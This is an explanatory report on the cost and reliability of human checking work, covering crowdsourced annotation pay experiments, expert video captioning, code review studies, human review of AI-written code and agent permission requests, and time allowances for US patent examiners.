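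The size and terms of the bonus also matter. A 5-cent bonus had little or no effect, and across the range tested, workers found 1.4 more typos for each additional dollar of bonus, with diminishing returns. Requiring workers to find 25% or 75% of the typos worked about equally well, but requiring 100% did not clearly beat having no bonus, possibly because some people gave up. A bonus for finding "at least 5 typos" worked worst. Workers offered it found 1.9 fewer typos than those asked for 25% of what others found, although 25% of 20 typos is also five. They apparently treated five as the amount of work expected.

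Yin and colleagues found no effect from varying an accuracy bonus between 4 and 32 cents. Ho and colleagues point out that even the smallest bonus was four times the basic payment of 1 cent per task, and that no group worked without a bonus. Changing the bonus partway through did affect quality. In a task with five differences to spot between two pictures, workers whose bonus fell from 32 cents to 4 did worse on the second picture, by about 0.8 differences relative to workers who stayed at 32. Raising the bonus from 4 cents to 32 improved performance by only 0.3 differences relative to staying at 4. An employer who introduces a generous bonus and later cuts it may therefore lose more quality than the bonus originally gained.

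### When effort does not help

Bonuses for accuracy can only work if trying harder improves the result. Ho and colleagues tested four tasks, each with a $1 bonus on top of 50 cents in base pay.

| Task | Needed for the bonus | Effect of the bonus | Did workers who took longer do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 75% of the typos others found | 1.3 more typos found | Yes, by 0.42 typos a minute |
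| Comparing pairs of images | 80% of pairs right | Better than any other payment tested | Yes, by 0.17 pairs a minute |
| Copying handwriting | 90% of words right | No clear effect | No |
| Transcribing accented speech | 80%, 85% or 90% of words right | No clear effect | No |

With handwriting, workers without a bonus already got 95% of the words right, so a bonus had little room to improve accuracy. With accented speech they got only 75% right, but the bonus still didn't help, apparently because they couldn't make out the words whatever the pay. A buyer in that position needs to hire people who know the accent.

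Ho and colleagues recommend a small pilot at fixed pay to see whether workers who take longer do better. The pilot is cheap and sensible, but the link between time and quality is only a correlation. Careful people may both work slowly and make fewer mistakes, in which case paying a careless person to slow down might achieve little.

The other requirement is that someone can tell whether an answer is right. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* notes that the studies of pay all used tasks with objective criteria, such as putting images in order. There are often no such criteria for judging which chatbot answer is more helpful, so a bonus has to depend on matching a majority or an expert, which rewards annotators for guessing what someone else will say.

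Cheating seems to be a smaller problem than buyers fear. *Making Better Use of the Crowd*, a tutorial on crowdsourcing research, describes an experiment in which workers reported the roll of a die and earned 25 cents per point, with no way to check their reports. Honest reports would have averaged 3.5, and the 175 workers averaged 3.91. When another 232 workers each reported thirty rolls, the average was 3.57 and only three people's totals were suspiciously high. These results are better evidence about fraud than about effort, because people who wouldn't lie about a die roll may still skim an article.

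### Nine million annotations

The pay experiments lasted minutes. Hata and colleagues looked at what happens over months, using three large datasets:

- 5.4 million image descriptions, which 2,674 workers wrote over nine months
- 830,000 questions with answers, which 2,179 workers wrote over three months
- about 2.5 million votes on those answers, which 3,913 workers cast over three months

All the workers were in the United States and had approval ratings of at least 95%. The tasks paid about $6 an hour. The busiest fifth of workers did about 90% of the work, and the top 1% of image describers each worked the equivalent of 45 eight-hour days.

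Hata and colleagues found that work quality changed little among people who completed at least 100 tasks, although they had expected workers to tire and get worse, or to learn how little they could get away with. Average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions and from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers, while voters' agreement with the majority rose from 88.1% to 89.0%. Individual workers' results moved by about 3 percentage points, some up and some down. The time voters took per vote fell by about 25%, from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4. Because the project paid by the task, this raised voters' hourly earnings but didn't reduce the buyer's cost per vote.

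A few workers did learn to save effort in a way that accuracy checks couldn't detect. They wrote bland sentences that were true of almost any picture and so added almost nothing to the dataset. Hata and colleagues classed about 7% of image describers and 2% of question writers this way, based on how repetitive their wording was.

These figures are good evidence that long-serving annotators don't steadily get worse, but weaker evidence that annotators don't get tired. People who were getting worse could leave before reaching 100 tasks. Hata and colleagues tracked each person from first task to last, so if accuracy dropped late each evening and recovered the next day, the drop would not show in the average. As the yes-to-everything example shows, a voter can also keep agreeing with the majority 88% of the time without much attention.

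### Who stays when standards rise

Hata and colleagues then ran an experiment to test whether workers were doing only as much as they had to. They randomly assigned 1,134 workers to one of two acceptance standards for judging whether captions matched pictures. The strict standard required workers to get 96% of their last 30 known-answer questions right, and the lenient one required 70%. Half of the workers could see their score. The researchers rejected work below the standard unless the worker got all three known-answer questions in the current batch right.

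Accuracy was about 93.5% under the lenient standard and 94.7% under the strict one. Workers made about a fifth fewer errors under the strict standard, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Those under the lenient standard made far fewer errors than they could have made and still been paid.

The standard had a much clearer effect on who stayed. Of the 267 workers who faced the strict standard and could see their scores, 200 stopped once they fell below it. Almost everyone who could see their score under the lenient standard carried on. The strict standard therefore worked mainly by filtering workers out, and it did so rather crudely. Someone who gets 94% of known-answer questions right will, by chance, have at least two wrong in the last 30 more than half the time, and two wrong was enough to fall below the strict standard of 96%. A buyer who wants to keep such workers should set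 a lower standard, such as 90%, which they would fall below only about a tenth of the time.

This seems to conflict with Ho and colleagues' finding that workers put in less effort when finding one typo guaranteed payment. The most likely reason is that the tasks differ. A proofreader can save several minutes by skimming, but someone deciding whether a picture shows a sailboat saves almost no time by being careless. Workers may also have stayed well above 70% to protect their approval ratings, which affect what other work they can get.

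Pay can affect who applies as well as how hard they work. Ho and colleagues removed the first effect from their image-comparison experiment. If they had advertised one task at $0.50 and another at $1.50, most workers would have chosen the better-paid one, and any difference in quality might have come from different people. They therefore assigned workers to a pay level first and showed each of them only that offer. An ordinary employer who raises pay gets both effects. A higher wage may bring in better annotators, but it also attracts weak ones and gives them a reason to stay, so it works best when the employer has a way to choose among them.

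A short trial may be enough to choose workers. In the question-writing data, a worker's average accuracy over the first five tasks predicted their accuracy at the end of their time on the project with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when assuming every worker was average. Five tasks took about 20 minutes and cost $2 at the project's rate. The test covered only people who went on to complete at least 200 tasks, so early accuracy may be a weaker predictor for applicants in general.

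Hata and colleagues conclude that buyers can cut back on known-answer questions once they have identified good workers, but this goes further than their evidence. The workers in the experiment stayed accurate while they faced known-answer questions and possible rejection, and nobody tested what they would do after the checks stopped.

The steady accuracy may also depend on workers being free to stop. Hata and colleagues contrast their workers with US Air Force personnel, whose mental performance declined over long mandatory shifts. Mechanical Turk workers could take a break or switch to something else whenever they were tired, and they had two and a half hours for a task that took about four minutes. A moderator with a quota of 1,500 items can't stop at will and has much less time to spare. Annotators on compulsory eight-hour shifts may not stay as accurate.

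### Training experts

AI developers increasingly need judgments that most people can't make, beyond simple ones such as whether a picture shows a sailboat. In Cen and colleagues' project, a model drafted detailed captions for short videos. People with experience in fields such as filmmaking and game design wrote critiques of the drafts, the model rewrote the captions, and a second person checked each result.

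Of more than 600 applicants, about 20 became captioners after several rounds of exams and further practice, and about eight of those became reviewers. A new annotator typically needed 1.5 to 3 months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy. Cen and colleagues call this training their largest single cost and the main reason they limited the first release to about 4,000 videos.

For a set of ten videos, the captioner earned $35 and the reviewer $15 if every task was at least 90% accurate. As accuracy fell, the captioner's pay dropped in $5 steps to $15, while the reviewer's rose in $5 steps to $35. The project therefore paid $50 per set regardless of accuracy, with more of it going to the reviewer when there were more mistakes to fix.

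This gives both the captioner and the reviewer a reason to be careful, but it also gives the reviewer a reason to report mistakes that aren't there. Captioners could appeal, and managers rechecked a random sample of the reviewers' work. Reviewers who made major errors had to redo the batch, and they were suspended after three such incidents. The scheme works only if managers do enough of this expensive checking to keep reviewers honest.

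The pay was low for skilled work. At the 15 minutes a video that the project recorded, $35 for ten videos comes to $14 an hour, compared with a median of $23.35 for US quality control inspectors. (The project recruited in both the US and China.)

At $5 a video, captioning and reviewing 4,000 videos costs $20,000. If 20 captioners each trained for ten hours a week at $12 an hour, over 1.5 to 3 months, their training would cost between $16,000 and $31,000, adding $4 to $8 per video. Spread over 40,000 videos, the training would add less than $1 per video. Expert annotation is therefore much cheaper for a developer who keeps the same people for years than for one who trains a new group for each project.

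The second check seems to have been worth paying for. A model trained on the checked critiques picked the better of two captions 90% of the time, compared with 73% for one trained on critiques from before the check. Some of that gain may come from the model learning the reviewers' preferences, because the test captions went through the same review process. The project also combined screening, training, bonuses and review, so its results don't isolate the effect of the pay scheme.

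### Errors in finished datasets

Cen and colleagues and their best annotators also examined at least 20 captions from each of eight published video datasets. TUNA-Bench, a benchmark captioned by trained annotators, scored highest overall, at 4.1 out of 5, but only 2.2 for its descriptions of camera work. Its annotators often confused cuts with zooms and left out on-screen text. These scores come from a rival team applying its own standards, and part of the shortfall is missing detail that TUNA-Bench's annotators may never have been asked to include. But mistaking a cut for a zoom is an error by any standard, and a model that described the shot correctly could lose marks when compared with the mistaken caption.

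People who edit AI drafts don't always catch the errors. For the PerceptionLM dataset, 200 annotators corrected captions that a model had drafted. Cen and colleagues still found frequent invented details in the corrected captions, along with new spelling mistakes that the annotators had presumably added. The researchers found no mention of a second review.

It can also be hard to tell whether a person did the work at all. For another dataset, VDC, the creators reported that people had inspected the captions. Cen and colleagues doubt that anyone revised them, because they are long, uniformly fluent and free of writing errors. Fluency is weak evidence, since a careful editor might leave fluent text alone. The many factual errors they found are stronger evidence. A buyer could test annotators directly by adding a few false details to the drafts.

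### The price of an explanation

He and colleagues measured how long professional annotators take to judge a pair of chatbot answers in conversations of three to five turns. A verdict took 56 seconds on average for harmlessness and 57 for helpfulness. The annotators then watched a replay of what they had done on screen and explained their reasoning aloud, which brought the total to about six minutes an item.

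The verdict times probably understate cost a little. He and colleagues removed idle pauses longer than 30 seconds to exclude breaks, but an employer may have to pay for those pauses, and during some of them people may have been reading without touching the mouse.

At $24 an hour, a verdict alone costs about 38 cents and a verdict with reasons costs about $2.30. At an expert's rate of $120 an hour, they cost $1.90 and $11.60. A developer could have six people judge the same pair without giving reasons for the price of one explained verdict.

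Whether the explanation is worth the extra labor depends on what the developer wants to learn. He and colleagues used the data to have language models predict how a particular annotator would judge new pairs. Adding the spoken reasons to that person's past verdicts raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% for harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% for helpfulness, a small gain for six times the labor. An auditor trying to understand why two annotators disagree would learn more from the reasons than from four extra votes. Having to give reasons might also make people judge more carefully, but this study couldn't detect that because the annotators gave their reasons only after deciding.

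## Code review of human-written and AI-written software

Code reviewers routinely explain their verdicts, because the author has to know what to fix, whereas annotators usually give a verdict without reasons. Code review also has the most quoted figures on how fast a person can check anything. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software with little supervision, are now making those rates harder to keep to.

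### What a reviewer sees and decides

A developer submits finished work as a proposed change, which the code-hosting site GitHub calls a pull request. The reviewer opens a "diff", which shows the lines the developer added or deleted, often alongside automated test results. The reviewer can comment on particular lines, ask for revisions, approve the change or reject it. After approval, someone merges the change into the shared code. The diff doesn't show the rest of the program, so to check whether the new lines break something elsewhere, the reviewer has to remember the other code or go and look at it.

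In studies of Microsoft, Google and open-source projects, only 14% to 25% of review comments pointed out a functional defect, according to Duerschmid's course text *Modern Code Review*, although most developers say they review code to find bugs. About three-quarters of the problems that developers fixed in review concerned readability and maintainability. Review also teaches junior developers and ensures that at least two people know each part of the program. If these other benefits have any value, dividing the whole cost of review by the number of bugs caught overstates the cost of catching each bug.

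Code review can be quick. Duerschmid reports 2018 figures for Google in which the median change was 24 lines long and more than three-quarters of changes had a single reviewer. The median wait was under an hour for a first response and under four hours for full approval. A reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would finish 24 lines in less than four minutes, so nobody was reading the change for nearly all of that wait.

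### The Cisco study and the 400-line limit

Guides for engineers commonly advise reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at under about 500 lines an hour, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes. Duerschmid's course text presents these as limits of human attention and, for all three, cites a 2006 study of Cisco developers building a teleconferencing product.

Smart Bear, a company that sold code review software, ran the study using its own tool. Its founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's that he wrote the book that reported the results. Over ten months, 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code, according to the company's summary on AgileConnection, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. That averages 1,280 lines a review, more than three times the recommended maximum of 400, so either a few very large changes dominated the total or many reviews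 exceeded the limit. Smart Bear had an interest in showing that reviews with its tool worked, but it had less at stake in whether the limit was 400 lines or 800.

How the researchers counted defects is a bigger problem. Conley explains in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* that the tool's own defect log was unreliable, so they read the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. They counted as a defect any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, so a clearer variable name counted the same as a fix for a crash. They found no defects in 61% of the reviews, and the average was 32 defects per 1,000 lines.

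Reviewers found the most defects per line in changes of under 200 lines. Those who read faster than 450 lines an hour scored below average 87% of the time. AgileConnection calculates the one-hour limit from the other two limits, since 400 lines at 400 lines an hour take one hour. Conley says the book also describes a sharp drop in effectiveness after about an hour.

Defects found per line would fall in large changes even if reviewers never got tired, so the drop doesn't by itself show that large changes wear them out. A large change often consists of moved files, renamed functions or routine code with few defects, whereas a ten-line change may be a delicate fix. A single comment on that ten-line change also counts as 100 defects per 1,000 lines. Finding defects can also slow a review, rather than the other way around, because the reviewer has to stop and write about each problem.

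There is also some plain arithmetic:

defects found per line = defects found per hour ÷ lines read per hour

The Cisco reviewers found about 15 defects an hour, and the rate varied little with the size of the change. At that rate, a reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour finds 50 defects per 1,000 lines, and one who reads 1,000 lines an hour finds 15, even if both stay equally alert. The faster reviewer may well be missing more defects for lack of time. Splitting a large change into four pieces won't help that reviewer unless the pieces together get more time than the whole did. At $120 an hour for an expert, each defect found costs $8 at either speed.

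### Dunsmore's students

The time limit also comes from an inspection experiment by Alastair Dunsmore and colleagues. *Making Software* (Oram and Wilson, 2010) published a curve from the experiment under the heading "Focus Fatigue". Reviewers found about one defect every ten minutes for an hour, and then the curve flattened.

The reviewers were 41 third-year computer science students. Each had up to two hours to review about 200 lines of Java containing ten known defects. On average, they stopped after a little under 80 minutes and found six or seven defects, including only about half a defect each after the first hour.

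By then a typical student had found about six of the ten defects, and some students had finished. The remaining four were the hard ones, including one in each version of the code that no student ever found, so even a fresh reader would have slowed down at that point. The students who found the fewest defects also worked longest, averaging 89 minutes against 71 for the best, which is hard to explain simply by attention running out. The experiment would have been informative about fatigue if the students had then reviewed a second program. It was more informative about what reviewers miss, because most of the hardest defects depended on code outside the 200 lines they were reviewing.

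A newer result has the same weakness as the Cisco one. Duerschmid cites an analysis of 212,687 pull requests by Mariotto and colleagues (2025), in which 66% to 75% of the defects reviewers detected were in changes of 200 to 400 lines. One can't tell whether reviewers did better on those changes without knowing how many defects the other changes contained.

A causal test would use a large code change with seeded faults. Experimenters would randomly assign reviewers to read it whole or in parts, with the same total time. To measure the effect of speed, they would randomly vary the time reviewers had for the same lines. To measure fatigue, they would shuffle the file order, so that a given fault came up in the tenth minute for some reviewers and the eightieth for others. They would then compare the share of seeded faults each group caught, and count false alarms separately.

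Small changes are still a good habit because they are easier to understand and undo. But neither the data from Cisco's reviews nor the data from Dunsmore's students establish that human attention fails at 400 lines or 60 minutes, so managers shouldn't use either number to calculate how many reviewers to hire.

### More reviewers, slower reading and longer queues

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) describes a randomized experiment at Lucent Technologies, run while a team was building a compiler for telephone-switching software. The experiment covered 88 inspections over 18 months, each of about 300 lines of code. For each inspection, the researchers randomly chose whether one, two or four people would review the code, and drew those people at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Reviewers read the code alone and then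 met to agree on a list of defects.

Four reviewers found no more defects per line than two. Two people reviewing in separate sessions did as well as two reviewing together. Having only one reviewer worked less well, and the researchers dropped that arrangement after seven inspections to protect the project. These results support paying for a second reviewer, but they call for caution about paying for a third.

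The lack of benefit from a third and fourth reviewer is puzzling, because reviewers rarely found the same defects. If two independent reviewers each catch 80% of defects, two-thirds of the defects they find between them will be found by both. If each catches 20%, the overlap is only 11%. The median overlap at Lucent was zero, which suggests that each reviewer caught a small share of the defects and that extra reviewers should have found many new ones. Porter and colleagues found that larger teams rejected more issues at the meeting, possibly including real defects. The comparison also included only 26 two-person and 13 four-person inspections, and some of the code was much more faulty than the rest, so a moderate benefit could have gone undetected. Detection rates could not be calculated because the total number of defects in the code was unknown.

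The cost per defect depends on what counts as a defect. In the Lucent experiment, only 18% of the issues that teams recorded were true defects, meaning violations of the requirements or design, or inefficiencies. Another 60% concerned style and readability, and 22% were false alarms. Teams typically spent 22 person-hours and found 12 true defects per 1,000 lines. At $120 an hour, that is about $220 per true defect, compared with $8 per defect at Cisco. Cisco's definition also includes style changes, and under it the Lucent figure would fall to about $50. The rest of the gap presumably reflects the meetings, the extra readers and the author's time.

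The limit on reading speed has better support than the other limits. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analyzed two sets of 371 and 246 programs, written by developers who reviewed their own work as part of a structured training process. Faster review was associated with a lower share of defects removed, even after adjusting for each developer's ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers caught more than half of the defects in their code. The adjustment addresses the objection that careless people both hurry and miss things, but some programs may be both quick to read and hard to find fault with, and people may review their own code differently from a colleague's. Reviewing 200 lines an hour costs $600 per 1,000 lines, twice the cost at 400 lines an hour.

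*Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015) examined 28,127 reviews at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. For each later bug fix, the study traced the lines that the fix removed to the change that had last touched them. By this method, 54% of reviews had approved a change that introduced a bug.

The study counted the bugs that got past reviewers but not the ones they caught, so it doesn't show that reviewers caught only 46% of bugs. It probably also overstates how many got through, because Mozilla's tracker mixes new features with bugs and the researchers treated every entry as a bug.

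Reviewers with more requests waiting were more likely to approve a change that later needed fixing, but the effect was small. If the statistical model uses natural logarithms, going from one waiting request to 20 adds about 4 percentage points to the risk. Doubling the size of the change adds about 7 percentage points, though later fixes are also more likely to touch a longer change because it has more lines. All the factors together explained only about an eighth of the variation. *Modern Code Review Performance and Human Factors*, a briefing on 18 studies, notes that busy reviewers are also less likely to accept a new request, and this may do as much harm as the extra faulty changes they approve.

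### How much code the agents write

The Cisco and Lucent reviewers checked code written by people. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026), the AI company Anthropic stated in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions that month. Daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. An engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 would now contribute 4,500, which would take more than 11 hours to read at 400 lines an hour.

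The 90% figure measures who produced the text, not who decided what to build, how many attempts an engineer threw away, or how much of the result anyone read. Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). Both figures can be true, because an AI system can write every line of a change after an engineer has redirected it. The 88% isn't a review rate either, since an engineer can steer an agent without reading its code, and a colleague may carefully review a change that needed no steering.

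*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) provides the most useful field data, from a company that ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If output did double, from 100 changes to 200, the number people reviewed would have risen by about half, from 89 to 136, and the number no person reviewed would have risen from 11 to 64.

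AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from a first human review to merging, and 22% longer overall. Queueing theory predicts that waits lengthen steeply as reviewers near full capacity, and the queue for substantive reviews never returned to its earlier speed. The company kept up by sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval instead.

Vendors' figures are more dramatic. In 2025, Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams, compared teams by their use of AI. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), teams using it heavily merged 98% more pull requests, their average pull request was 154% larger, review took 91% longer and bug counts were 9% higher. These figures imply about 45% fewer bugs per merged pull request, though people usually quote them as a warning. They are weak evidence of AI's effect either way, because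 teams that adopt AI heavily may differ from others in many ways.

### Changes that nobody visibly reviewed

Outsiders can look for traces of review in public code on GitHub. Several research teams have used AIDev, a collection of agent-written pull requests from 2025. AIDev's most detailed part covers 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 fairly popular projects, and OpenAI's Codex wrote about two-thirds of them, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026).

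*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of the AI-written pull requests it studied in public projects had no recorded review. Another 23% had reviews only from software agents, and the remaining 16% had some human participation. These figures may understate how often people check AI-written code. A maintainer (a person who looks after an open-source project) can read a change and merge it without writing anything, and the person who gave the agent its task may have read the result before submitting it.

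By contrast, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which draws on the same collection, found that only 1,249 of 11,048 closed pull requests in more popular projects, or 11%, had no human comment. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of projects and from counting any human comment instead of a recorded review. Neither figure measures the share of changes that nobody read. Review coverage of agents' pull requests is lower than that of people's but has been improving, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026).

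Maintainers merged 61% of the 11,048 pull requests. Duerschmid reports that they merged 83.8% of a separate sample of 567 pull requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, many without further changes. That is still a lower rate than for human-written pull requests from the same people and projects, according to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), which also cites a finding that most rejected agent pull requests were closed without any comments on the code. A lack of comments can mean either that a maintainer approved a change with little scrutiny or that nobody wanted it enough to argue for it.

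Submitting a bad change now takes almost no effort, but a person still has to spend time rejecting it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers and found that 60.7% called low-effort AI-generated submissions from newcomers a problem, and 25.9% called them a major one. A project could shift some of the burden back to newcomers by limiting how many open pull requests each may have.

### Faults that turn up later

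If lighter review were letting many more faults through, developers should be undoing, or reverting, more merged changes. At the company with the doubling order, the share of changes that reverted earlier ones fell slightly, and developers who used more AI did not have more reverts. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it can't rule out a slower decline, since developers revert only the faults they notice and often fix a fault with a new change instead. The researchers lacked file-level data and present the evidence as suggestive.

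Evidence from public projects is mixed. According to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), the software researchers Rahman and Shihab (2026) found that developers modify agent-written code less often than human-written code, but that a larger share of the modifications are corrections. The total number of corrections could therefore be higher or lower. Research on the Cursor coding agent, cited by Duerschmid, found a brief gain in speed after adoption and lasting increases of 41% in code complexity and 30% in warnings from automated checks. Complex code takes longer to review, so faster writing may mean more work for whoever checks the next change.

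All these data involve coding agents from 2025 or the first half of 2026, and newer models write better code.

### What AI reviewers cost and catch

Developers now have AI check the code too. Of 2,590 people surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 82% had used AI for review, and most of those used it at least half the time. Interviews suggested that they were doing so because of the growing number of pull requests.

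When Anthropic launched a code review service in March 2026, it said reviews would cost $15 to $25 on average. An engineer paid $120 an hour who reads 400 lines an hour would get through Google's median 24-line change in under four minutes, for about $7, so an AI review can cost more than a human one for small changes. At the same rates, human reading of a 1,000-line change would cost $300, and the AI review would be far cheaper even at several times its average price.

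The benefits of this spending are harder to establish. Atlassian, a project-management software company, tested its own AI reviewer on more than 1,900 code repositories. Duerschmid reports that 38.7% of the AI reviewer's comments led to a change in the code, that pull requests moved through 30.8% faster and that human reviewers' workload fell by 35.6%. The 38.7% is closer to precision than to a detection rate, so it doesn't show how many faults the AI reviewer missed, which could be measured by seeding the code with known faults.

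AI review can also create work for people. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) followed open-source projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer. After adoption, maintainers dealt with about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests, or roughly 25% more comments in all. Contributors submitted more changes in the first month, apparently encouraged by the new tool. Open-source projects don't control how many changes people submit, as a company can with its own staff, which may be why these maintainers lost time while Atlassian's reviewers gained it.

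According to Duerschmid, advanced models can sometimes repair up to 60% of the insecure code that other models write, but do poorly at finding vulnerabilities in their own code. Current models may have improved on this. Still, a company that uses the same model to write and review code should test the writer and reviewer together, using seeded faults of the kind that model tends to produce.

### Approving an agent's requests

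A coding agent may also pause to ask permission to run a command or edit a file. When Anthropic introduced an automatic mode for Claude Code in March 2026, it reported that users approved 93% of these requests.

Most requests are harmless, so a perfectly careful user might approve 99% of them. The 93% approval rate therefore doesn't prove that people click "yes" without looking. The 7% that users refused may have been dangerous commands, or harmless ones that weren't what the user had in mind. If one request in 1,000 would do real damage, a user who refuses 7% at random would stop 7% of the damaging requests, while a careful user with the same approval rate could stop them all.

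An employer could tell the two apart by planting bad requests in a test environment where approving them does no harm. Even when the answers are easy, handling 100 requests a day at ten seconds each takes about 17 minutes, or $33 of an engineer's time. Letting the agent run routine commands without asking, and ask only about risky ones, would save most of that money, and a larger share of the remaining requests would be worth refusing.

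## Patent examiners and the hours allowed per application

In the code-review studies, the effect of reading speed was hard to separate from the difficulty of the code and the skill of the reader. Patent examination allows a better comparison, because examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office (the Patent Office) get fewer hours per application when they are promoted but keep doing much the same work.

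### The examiner's task

A patent application describes an invention and lists claims, which define what the patent would cover. A supervisor assigns it, usually at random, to one of the eight to fifteen examiners in a unit for that technology. The examiner searches for "prior art", mainly earlier patents and publications, to decide whether the invention is new and not obvious. To reject a claim as not new, the examiner needs a single earlier document that covers it. Rejecting a claim as obvious takes longer, because the examiner may have to combine several documents and explain why an ordinary specialist would have done the same. The examiner writes to the applicant accepting or rejecting the claims, and the applicant amends them or argues back. The examiner then grants the patent or issues a final rejection. This work takes the examiner an average of 19 hours, spread over years.

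The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't state a ground for rejection must grant it. The examiner must give written reasons for a rejection but almost none for an approval. Lemley (2001) pointed out in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* that applicants could refile as often as they liked, even after a final rejection, so an examiner could be sure of getting rid of a persistent applicant only by granting the patent.

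Examiners also have a quota of credits, which managers strongly encourage them to meet every two weeks. They earn up to two credits per application, originally one for the first letter and one when the case closes. The hours allowed depend on the technology and the examiner's federal pay grade. Each promotion cuts the hours by roughly 10% to 15%, presumably because experienced examiners work faster. One junior examiner described the job as "essentially fighting for my life" to consultants in 2010.

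### The same examiner with less time

For *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) collected data on 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onward and decided by July 2012. They used staff rosters to determine the grade and experience of about 9,000 examiners. These examiners granted 68% of the applications.

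Senior examiners may differ from junior ones in many ways, including in who chooses to stay. The statistical model therefore gives each examiner a separate baseline and estimates how that person's decisions change from grade to grade:

chance of a grant = examiner's baseline + year effect + grade effect + experience effect

The table shows the hours allowed in one of the most complex fields and one of the simplest, along with the estimated rise in the grant rate since grade GS-7.

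| Grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Rise in grant rate (points) | Rise after adjusting for experience (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
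| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

As the hours allowed per application fall by roughly half, the grant rate rises by 10 to 19 percentage points. The two estimates differ because examiners gain a year of experience each calendar year, which makes the effects of experience and calendar year hard to separate. The model can do so only by assuming that examiners within the same two-year band of experience are alike.

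Examiners also seem to search less at higher pay grades. On average, they supplied 55% of the prior art cited in granted patents. Frakes and Wasserman found that this share fell by 5 points between GS-7 and GS-14, or 2 points after adjusting for experience. This is a crude measure, since the share also falls if applicants cite more. The mix of rejections is better evidence. Obviousness, the most time-consuming ground, fell by 5 points as a share of all grounds for rejection, from an average of 45%, while the other grounds did not decline.

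These shifts are small compared with the rise in grants, possibly because the data record whether an examiner made any obviousness rejection, but not how strong it was or how many claims it covered. A hurried examiner may still make such a rejection, then withdraw it when the applicant argues against it.

Frakes and Wasserman tested whether the additional grants were mistakes or the junior examiners had been too strict. They took 172,103 US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Both foreign offices allowed 44% of these inventions. The rate was 7 percentage points lower for patents that examiners had granted at GS-14 than for those granted at GS-7.

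That drop implies that the additional patents were much weaker than average. If these inventions followed the overall pattern, an examiner at GS-7 would grant about 54 of 100 applications, and about 27 of those would succeed at both foreign offices. At GS-14, the examiner would grant about 72, and about 31 would succeed at both. So only about 4 of the additional 18 patents would succeed at both, compared with half of the original 54. Failing abroad doesn't prove that a patent is invalid, because applicants sometimes drop an application for business reasons, but they have no obvious reason to do that more often after their US examiner is promoted.

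### Could something else explain it?

The longer examiners stayed in one grade, the more their grant rates tended to fall, which suggests that they don't simply grow more lenient with age. After nine years at GS-14, examiners' grant rates were over 5 percentage points lower than when they arrived. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to build better rejections, but that each promotion takes away some of the time they need to do so.

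Higher pay is unlikely to explain why grant rates rise after promotion, because they don't rise when examiners get raises within a grade. The rules for bonuses and credits don't change on promotion. The Patent Office also doesn't seem to promote examiners for granting more patents. Examiners who took eight years or more to get from GS-12 to GS-14 had granted patents more often than those who took three years or less, though the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustments.

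A change in the mix of cases is also unlikely to explain the rise, because applications are assigned almost at random. From GS-11 upward, examiners of every grade received about the same proportion of applications from large organizations, and the proportion already filed abroad didn't change meaningfully at any grade. Adjusting for technology and the features of each application reduced the 18.6-point rise only to 16.5 points.

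The study does not measure examiners' confidence. Steadily growing confidence would not explain why grant rates fall within a grade, but a boost in confidence that came with each promotion and then wore off would produce the same pattern as a cut in hours.

Lighter supervision is the most serious alternative explanation for the rise in grant rates. A senior colleague must sign off on a junior examiner's decisions, and the last two promotions in the table let examiners sign off on some, and then all, of their own decisions. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, which left formal supervision unchanged. Informal changes in supervision could explain this pattern only if supervisors relaxed at each promotion and then became stricter again over the following years.

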